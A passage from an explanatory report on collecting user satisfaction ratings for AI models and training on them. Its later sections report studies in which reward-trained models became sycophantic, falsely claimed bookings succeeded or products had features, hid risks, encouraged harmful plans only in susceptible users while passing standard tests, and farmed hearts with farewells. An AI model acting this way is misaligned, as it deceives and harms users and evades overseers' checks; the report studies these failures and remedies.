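Showing the survey early reaches users who would later leave in frustration, but it misses whatever frustrates them. The traveller would have been happy after the second reply, which gave her the photograph rules, because she didn't yet know her passport would be late. Operators should store the trigger with each rating and report results separately for each trigger. Otherwise, a change in how often each trigger fires could change the average rating even if the assistant stays the same.

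Asking at the wrong moment also annoys people. A blog post, *Disable "How is Claude doing this session" feedback prompts in Claude Code*, criticizes the survey for appearing "mid-flow" and explains how to turn it off. The results then exclude users who do so. For a programming assistant, the end of a task is a more natural time to ask than a pause, because programmers often pause to test the assistant's output.

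### Users who leave before the survey

The average survey rating can rise while the service gets worse. In an invented example, satisfied users would rate a chat 5 and dissatisfied users 2. All satisfied users stay until the survey appears, and a quarter of the people who see it answer. An update then makes the assistant repeat itself, so more users are dissatisfied and more of them leave before the survey. The average rises if dissatisfied users now make up a smaller share of those who answer.

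| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied users | 700 | 600 |
| Dissatisfied users | 300 | 400 |
| Dissatisfied users who see the survey | 200 | 80 |
| Answers from satisfied users | 175 | 150 |
| Answers from dissatisfied users | 50 | 20 |
| Average in the survey | 4.33 | 4.65 |
| Average if everyone had answered | 4.10 | 3.80 |

The usual response rate is the number of answers divided by the number of people who saw the survey, so it doesn't count chats that never reached the survey. It is 25% in both columns, even though the share of all chats that reached the survey fell from 90% to 68%. A report should therefore give the number of chats started, surveys shown and surveys answered.

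Park, Cha and Rhim (2018), in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, tried to estimate how satisfied customers were when they didn't answer the end-of-chat survey. They analysed 166,843 chats between Samsung's customers and human support staff. Only 16.2% of the customers answered the survey, and 20.3% of those were dissatisfied. The researchers trained a neural network on the rated chats and applied it to the unrated ones, where it classified 54.5% of the customers as dissatisfied.

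The network's errors don't explain the gap if they were similar in both groups. On rated chats that the researchers had kept for testing, it detected 82.5% of dissatisfied customers and, by calculation from the published results, wrongly flagged about 20% of the rest. If $d$ is the true share of dissatisfied customers among those who stayed silent, then

$$0.545 = 0.825\,d + 0.20\,(1-d), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \approx 0.55.$$

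However, the network may have been less accurate for silent customers. Three people read 100 of the unrated chats, and agreement between their majority verdicts and the network's predictions was low (kappa = 0.296). The study is good evidence that silent customers were less satisfied than those who answered, but the 55% is a rough estimate.

Thumbs ratings can have the opposite bias. In the deployed assistant that Morandi and Viswanathan cite, dissatisfied users seemed far more likely to click. Users can click thumbs-down as soon as a reply annoys them, while an end-of-chat survey reaches only those who stay. Neither bias is universal, so each operator needs to measure the bias in its own system. One way is to show the survey mid-chat to a random sample of users and compare the answers of those who then leave with those of users who stay.

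### One question or several

Code Canary, a feedback tool for programming assistants, asks three questions after each task: whether the assistant completed it, how good the code was, and how many corrections the programmer had to make. *Introducing: Code Canary* (2026) estimates that this takes about ten seconds. The answers distinguish a failed task from one that succeeded after six attempts, which a single score can't do.

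Longer surveys tend to keep the most committed users. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a general survey about chat assistants, 81.4% of people who finished every section used assistants daily, compared with 28.7% of those who stopped partway. Those who finished were somewhat more satisfied with ChatGPT (3.83 against 3.50). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but only 20 people who stopped partway had rated ChatGPT, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

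A sensible default for an assistant is to ask "Did you get what you came for?" and "How satisfied are you with this conversation?" The first question needs a "don't know yet" option, since users who can't tell would otherwise have to guess. Asking for a reason only when users give a low score keeps the survey short for everyone else.

### Satisfaction and correctness

A satisfied user may have received a wrong answer. Two studies that collected overall ratings of language model assistants provide different amounts of evidence about this.

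Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, asked 712 people in 23 countries for their recent conversations with assistants. The resulting collection, User Reported Scenarios (URS), contains 1,846 cases from 15 services, sorted into six purposes such as factual questions, advice and leisure. Participants also reported how satisfied they were with assistants for each purpose. GPT-4 scored ten assistants' answers to the collected questions, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with users' reported experience.

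That figure is less informative about single conversations than it looks. Participants gave their satisfaction by purpose, so the figure compares averages, which largely cancel out differences between users and between conversations. If it rests on only six averages, one per purpose, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.60 to 0.99. The PersTurnBench evaluator of Wang and colleagues reached a correlation of only 0.28 on whole-session ratings from the same dataset, URS. The two evaluators differ, but much of the gap probably comes from predicting individual ratings instead of averages.

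GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer and judged it by five criteria chosen for the purpose, so its scores aren't an independent test of correctness either. The benchmark also uses only the opening question of each conversation, so it can't show how later turns affected satisfaction.

*Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, SIGDIAL 2026) compared users' ratings with experts' answers. The researchers recruited 49 programmers to use GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line assistant, to check whether a medical records program met requirements drawn from HIPAA, a US health privacy law. For each requirement, Copilot had to decide how far the program met it, explain why, and identify the relevant code. Participants rated their agreement with each part of its answer from 1 to 4, where 3 meant "agree". After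 quality checks, 34 dialogues with 406 turns remained.

| Part of Copilot's answer | Match with experts | Users' average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How far the program meets the requirement | 0.381 | 3.27 |
| Why | 0.520 | 3.31 |
| Where the relevant code is | 0.203 | 3.34 |

The first and last matches are F1 scores. The middle one, BERTScore, measures how similar two texts are in meaning, not the percentage of explanations that are correct. The 0.203 is also doubtful, because the precision and recall given with it are 0.151 and 0.142, and F1 can't normally be higher than both. Whether or not that figure is right, users agreed most with the part where Copilot did very badly. In one case, the participant strongly agreed even though the requirement was about creating passwords and Copilot cited code for resetting them.

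Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues also fitted a PARADISE model, the regression described earlier, to users' satisfaction in 32 dialogues. They started with 21 possible predictors and removed the weakest one at a time until three remained. Users were less satisfied when Copilot's replies were longer (weight −0.583) and when the dialogue contained more turns labelled "given data" (−0.485), and more satisfied when Copilot took the initiative (0.422). Task success was among the predictors removed, and the researchers conclude that correctness did not predict satisfaction.

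The regression is too small to support that conclusion. Task success was the last predictor removed, with a p-value of 0.134. The remaining weights have standard errors of about 0.17, so a study of this size would miss a true task-success weight of 0.33, the value in the TOOT train system, about half the time. The effect of "given data" is also ambiguous. The number of such turns was almost perfectly correlated with the total number of turns (0.981), so users may just have disliked long dialogues.

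The comparison with the experts is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the regression. It shows that people can approve of wrong answers when checking them is hard, but not that they ignore errors they notice. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark built from cases of user dissatisfaction, is consistent with this. Factual errors account for only 6.8% of its cases, while long-winded replies, misunderstood requests and incomplete tasks account for 63.8%. Users can see that a reply is too long, but may not find out that it is wrong until later, if at all.

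### Asking again later

A follow-up survey some days after the chat is worth sending if the user will have learned something new about the answer, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the operator could act on the result. Passport advice, code that has to run for weeks and repair instructions all meet these conditions. Small talk doesn't, because the user already knows at the end of the chat whether she enjoyed it. A legal or medical explanation that the user never gets to test doesn't either, so the operator needs an expert to check it.

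The follow-up should ask what happened ("Did the repair hold?") before it asks for an opinion. It should go to people who answered the first survey, so the operator can compare each person's two answers. Suppose 200 people answer both times. At first, 160 say the advice worked. A week later, 30 of them say it didn't, and 5 of the other 40 now say it did. The share of successes has fallen from 80% to 67.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 7 to 18 points. Comparing two different groups would require more people, and a difference between the groups could come from who chose to answer.

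This comparison also shows where a follow-up is unnecessary. If hardly anyone changes their answer about recipes, the operator can stop following up on recipe chats and follow up on programming chats instead. People who answer twice are still a selected group, so the 67.5% doesn't describe all users.

### Adding a few turn ratings

*Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) notes that one Alexa Prize conversation could contain both good and bad segments. A few turn ratings are therefore a useful addition to the overall score. Rating every reply would be too much work, since the Copilot dialogues averaged 12 turns. Two ratings per chat are enough if the operator chooses the replies well.

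After the overall question, the survey can show the user the last reply and one earlier reply picked at random, and ask for a rating of each. In a chat with $N$ replies, the earlier one stands for $N-1$ replies, so the estimated average is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r_N + (N-1)\,r_j}{N},$$

where $r_N$ is the rating of the last reply and $r_j$ the rating of the random one. If a chat has 12 replies and the user gives the last one a 2 and the earlier one a 5, the estimate is 4.75. For one chat this is very imprecise, because the random reply may have been the only good one. Over hundreds of chats the errors average out, and the operator can see whether overall ratings follow the last reply more closely than the rest.

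Asking users to rate a random reply is an inefficient way to find faults. The operator can instead ask users who give a low overall score to pick the reply where the conversation went wrong, or "no single reply", and give a reason. The operator should keep ratings of these replies out of the average, since users picked the replies for being bad.

The overall rating should come first, so that the turn ratings can't influence it. The software should save it as soon as the user clicks, because some users will close the window when they see a second question.

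## Training assistants on user ratings

Companies can also train an assistant on user ratings so that it writes more replies that users rate highly. A bias in the ratings then affects the replies as well as the company's assessment of them.

### From a rating to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, then updates the model to make the higher-rated responses more likely.

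Users can't rate every reply that an assistant tries out in training, so companies train a reward model to predict their ratings. Training then looks for the assistant $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the assistant's reply and $r(x,y)$ is the predicted rating. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original assistant $\pi_0$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two assistants' replies differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

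In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) rewarded a chatbot for asking questions. Without the penalty, it asked nothing but questions, made every sentence as long as possible, and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Adding the penalty kept the language plausible, but the penalty only limits how much training can change the chatbot, so it can't correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

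The company also has to decide which ratings count towards which reply. Let $m_n$ be the user's mark for reply $n$ and $R$ her rating of the whole dialogue. Three possible rewards for reply $n$ are

$$G_n = m_n, \qquad G_n = m_n + \gamma m_{n+1} + \gamma^2 m_{n+2} + \dots, \qquad G_n = R.$$

The first method uses only the reply's own mark. The second, which Jaques and colleagues used, adds the marks for later replies, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 so that more distant replies count less. The third gives every reply the final rating.

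Rewarding an assistant for the rating of each individual reply encourages it to please the user at every turn, regardless of what happens later. The traveller who needed a passport rated the first three replies 5, so training on her ratings would teach the assistant to list documents without checking the travel date. It would also teach the assistant to avoid giving bad news, because she rated the reply that did so 2.

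If the final rating is the reward, all four replies get a 1, including the letter the user liked. The methods for splitting an overall score try to avoid this. A final rating also encourages the assistant to close pleasantly and end the conversation early. If the assistant had written "Your application is ready, have a wonderful trip!" straight after the letter, she might have left and rated the conversation 5 before finding out that her passport would be late.

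### Early results from votes and conversation length

In early experiments, users explicitly rated replies too rarely for the ratings to be very useful. Jaques and colleagues let people vote replies up or down and collected about 45,000 pairs of messages and replies. The chatbot they trained on these votes received no more upvotes from new users than chatbots trained on other rewards, such as avoiding repetition. The researchers concluded that users hadn't voted often enough.

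Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, instead trained a reward model on user behaviour recorded in every conversation on Chai, an app where people chat with invented characters. For each message, the reward model scored four replies from the unchanged chatbot, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score.

The researchers tried several labels for a good reply. Under the continuation label, a reply was good if the user kept talking. Under the no-retry label, it was good unless the user pressed the button for a new version. They gave new users different reward models for 30 days and compared them with users whose chatbot had none:

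| The reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. But training on the label that lengthened conversations most gave the smallest improvement in retention. The retention figures of 12.1% and 24.7% each have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between them is probably real. A user may keep talking because the last reply was confusing or didn't answer her question, whereas a request for a new reply is a direct sign that she disliked the old one.

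Chai also asked users for star ratings on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which could be chance, while one trained to predict at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. When most ratings are the maximum, the few low ones may be more informative than the difference between three and four stars.

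### Meta's heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, on heart reactions, which users leave by holding a finger on a reply and choosing the emoji. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, and users often leave it as a warm way to end the conversation.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough positive examples. The model scores a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. They combined it with two other reward models trained on annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety. The assistant wrote four replies to each prompt, and training used the best one.

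The three trained versions differed only in the weight on hearts, with the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Users were randomly assigned to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
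| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The 28% increase is well supported, but the 9.7% is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and Han and colleagues calculated it as if every prompt were independent. Many prompts come from the same people, and some people use hearts much more than others, so the correct interval is probably wider and may include zero.

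Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions (such as "How can I help you further?") as the baseline. In one example, the assistant responds to a user's greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing her a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive version says goodbye each time.

These farewells show that what a rating rewards doesn't depend only on whether it applies to a single reply or a whole conversation. Training on hearts, which users give to single replies, rewards pleasing replies. But because users often give hearts at the end, it also rewards ending the conversation, as training on a final rating can. Chai's continuation label has the opposite effect, because a farewell that the user doesn't answer counts as a bad reply, even if she had everything she needed.

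The farewells explain only a small part of the extra hearts, however. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, so about 0.2% of them did. The aggressive version used "bye" in an extra 2.1% of replies, which would raise the overall heart rate by about 0.002 percentage points. The actual rise was 0.028 points, so the extra farewells account for about 7% of it.

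Most of the remaining increase in hearts probably came from a more cheerful tone. The replies contained more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues also found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so even without the obvious farewells, the assistant would have learned to sound warmer but not to be more accurate.

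Han and colleagues report drops in helpfulness of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the scores have no natural zero. The helpfulness model was trained on pairs of replies, assuming that annotators prefer reply A to reply B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r$ is a reply's score. If the scores still follow that formula, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's, which scores 0.25 lower, about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time.

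A heart or a thumb may also be a reaction to an earlier reply, and Han and colleagues worried that a reward model couldn't detect this. They ran a test on a public dataset in which annotators had compared two replies to the same message. The researchers kept one reply from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at choosing the better reply than one trained on the pairs. The test shows that single labels can replace comparisons, but it leaves the original worry unresolved because the annotators had judged the last reply, so every label belonged to the right turn.

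### Hearts and retention

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. They used a logistic regression to predict whether a new user would still be active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in the share with a thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in the share with a thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

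This doesn't show that more hearts cause more people to stay. The regression controlled for the number of prompts and generated images on the first day, but not for how much a person liked the assistant to begin with. Someone who enjoys chatting with it will both give hearts and return. An assistant can collect more hearts by saying goodbye warmly without making anyone enjoy it more.

Even if the link were causal, the aggressive version would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. It raised the rate of heart reactions from 0.10% to 0.128%, which is 0.0028 of a ten-percentage-point step, and $1.08^{0.0028} \approx 1.0002$. Comparing how many users returned in the three randomly assigned groups would be a much better test, because on average the groups liked the assistant equally at the start.

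### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May adds that the update had introduced a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down, and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

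OpenAI also says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a model of thumbs scores them 0.4 and 0.8. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and thumbs have a weight of $w$, the flattering reply wins when

$$0.6 + 0.8w > 0.8 + 0.4w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w > 0.5.$$

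Either of two changes alone raises $w$ from 0 to 0.3, and training still favours the honest reply, but both together raise $w$ to 0.6, which makes training favour flattery.

OpenAI's tests didn't prevent the release of a sycophantic update. The results of its automated evaluations were generally good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reactions.

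The A/B test was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had also used ratings of this kind to train the updated model. If users give flattering answers a thumbs up, the same bias raises both the training reward and the test result. To find such a problem, a company needs at least one measure that it didn't train on and that doesn't depend on whether users were pleased.

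OpenAI's account is good evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed in this case. Several things changed at once, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it gives no results for the update without the thumbs signal.

### Targeting susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training on user ratings can also produce harmful behaviour towards only a few users. This is harder to notice than sycophancy towards everyone.

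They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. Other language models played the users. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from replies marked good or bad and doesn't need comparisons. After each round, the new model talked to the simulated users again. There were four kinds of conversation:

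- In therapy-like talks, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about something harmful, such as trying a cigarette, it learned to leave out the risks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

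At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward them. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The small share offers little protection because the model can distinguish the users. Let $p$ be the share of susceptible users, $a$ the extra reward that a harmful reply earns from them, and $b$ the reward it loses with everyone else. A model that treats all users alike gains from harmful replies only if

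$$p\,a > (1-p)\,b.$$

With $p = 0.02$, $a$ would have to be more than 49 times as large as $b$. A model that can recognise susceptible users gives harmful replies only to them, so it loses nothing with other users and gains whenever $a$ is positive. A smaller $p$ only gives the model fewer examples to learn from.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, because those tests contain no users of the kind it had learned to target. Williams and colleagues recommend checking conversations like those in training. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations would see two harmful ones on average, with a 13% chance of seeing none.

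They also tried two ways of preventing the behaviour. Adding safety training data, even up to 75% of the total, reduced the behaviour only slightly but improved the model's test scores, which made it look safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

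The study's main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers decided how users susceptible to manipulation would react, and some of the reactions were extreme. The study therefore can't show how many real users reward harmful replies. It shows that if even a few do, and their messages distinguish them from other users, training on their ratings can teach a model to recognize them. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the study provides little evidence about manipulation that develops over a long dialogue.

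### Rating after the outcome

One remedy is to collect the rating after the user knows the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated this for a shopping assistant, using a language model to play a customer who needed a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The simulated customer talked to the assistant, chose a product or none, found out whether the product met the requirement, and only then picked the better of two conversations. One assistant was trained on these choices, and a second on choices made before the outcome was known.

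The researchers tested both assistants on 200 people, who rated the conversation before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. "True utility" is −1 if the person bought a product without the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
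|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In an ordinary end-of-chat survey, buyers would have rated the two assistants as equally good. The first had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, and buyers noticed only when the products arrived.

This remedy works only if someone can find out or simulate the outcome. That was possible in the shop because a table listed every product's features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages, as with career or medical advice. Surveying users later avoids the simulation, but it is slow and misses those who don't respond.

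Some bad advice also has no visible outcome. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything received no new information before their second rating. If an assistant wrongly persuades someone that no product suits her, she never finds out. This check would also miss the model that steered users away from booking, for the same reason.

### Looking ahead over later turns

Another remedy is to reward a reply for later ratings as well as its own, which addresses the bias against clarifying questions. In the earlier example, a guess had a 3% chance of a thumbs up, while a question had no chance of one but led to an answer with a 4% chance. If later ratings are multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, the question has an expected reward of $0.04\gamma$, which is higher than the guess's 0.03 when $\gamma$ is above 0.75.

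Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied this idea without using marks from users. The reward for the reply $m_j$ at turn $j$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t_{j+1:j+w})\bigr],$$

where $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, and $t_{j+1:j+w}$ is a possible continuation of up to $w$ turns. A language model that knows the user's goal plays the user in these continuations. The score $R^*$ adds up how well the conversation achieves the goal and how interactive another language model finds it, then subtracts a penalty for length.

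In one case, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply provides a complete program based on several wrong guesses, and the other asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program. When the score covered two or three turns, the question scored much higher, because the simulated user's answer led to a correct program.

In simulated document editing, rewarding the assistant over a window of one to three turns produced better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction than rewarding only the immediate reply. Wu and colleagues considered two turns a good compromise between quality and computation.

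In another test of CollabLLM, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. They rated the interaction so far every three turns, then rated the document and the whole interaction at the end. Compared with the same model without the training, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. Between turns 6 and 9, ratings rose for CollabLLM and fell for the model without the training.

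This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that looking ahead caused the improvement. The human study compared the trained assistant only with the original model and the same model instructed to ask questions. Neither had been trained on immediate rewards, and only the simulations compared immediate rewards with forward-looking ones.

Looking ahead can also lead a model to ask too many questions. In a test with ambiguous and clear questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. One participant complained that it asked for information she had already given.

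A short window also misses later consequences, so a false claim that a booking succeeded still looks like a success two turns later. Real users may behave differently from the simulated one. If they leave when they get a question instead of an answer, for example, the reward for asking will be too high.

### Limiting the weight

A company can also keep training on user ratings but give them less weight. In the Meta experiment, lowering the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 removed the repeated goodbyes and most of the loss in helpfulness. Han and colleagues recommend trying several weights and consider 0.1 a good balance.

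However, the moderate version still used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asked only about half as many follow-up questions. Lowering a signal's weight weakens the incentive for a bad habit but doesn't remove it. Even in the aggressive version, Han and colleagues' heart model had a weight of only 0.3 out of a total of 1.3, or 23%, but adding it reduced helpfulness's share from 70% to 54%. A company that adds a new signal should therefore check how much influence the old ones lose. OpenAI thinks such a loss is what went wrong with GPT-4o.

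Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a stricter rule that would count hearts only for replies that already score high on helpfulness. This should stop an assistant from saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello, but it wouldn't stop a false claim that also scores high on helpfulness.

### Using ratings only to rank replies

The most cautious approach is to use user signals only to rank finished replies, as Nie and colleagues did for Meta's user-created characters. In March 2026, they wrote that user signals remain noisy despite extensive filtering, and that how to use them effectively in reinforcement learning "remains an open research question". They had also tested models of hearts, thumbs down and written feedback, but didn't use those models even for ranking.

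Ranking limits how much a single round of selection can change. If an assistant writes a certain kind of reply with probability $q$, at least one of $N$ independent attempts will be of that kind with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. Selection can't make it more common than that. For replies with "bye", which make up 0.72% of the baseline's replies, choosing the best of four can raise the share to at most

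$$1 - (1 - 0.0072)^4 \approx 2.8\%.$$

But the limit applies to each round separately. If the assistant learns from the selected replies and the process repeats, the maximum after the second round is about 11%. Han and colleagues' training also used the best of four replies in repeated rounds, so the difference between ranking and direct training is smaller than it sounds. The outcome depends on how many rounds there are and how much weight users' ratings have in each.

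Ranking candidate replies can also have large effects without further training of the assistant. Chai used reward models only to choose among replies, and conversations became up to 70% longer. If the reward model is trained on the wrong label, the assistant will consistently show users the wrong reply.

A reward model can also rank whole versions of an assistant. Across ten versions that Meta had not trained directly on hearts, the average score from Han and colleagues' heart model correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They propose using the model to block updates that would reduce hearts, alongside checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The other checks are essential because the aggressive version, which frequently said goodbye, had the highest heart score of the three.

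Nie and colleagues also compare the selected replies with the rejected ones for features such as length and number of emojis, to catch habits that are being selected for no good reason. They distrust a new version if their reward model scores it too highly. After V12 failed, they decided that the reward model should rate the new version's replies above the old one's less than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. V12 had exceeded this limit with the reward model trained on user traffic but reached only 43.7% with the one trained on internal conversations, a disagreement that could be seen before users lost interest.
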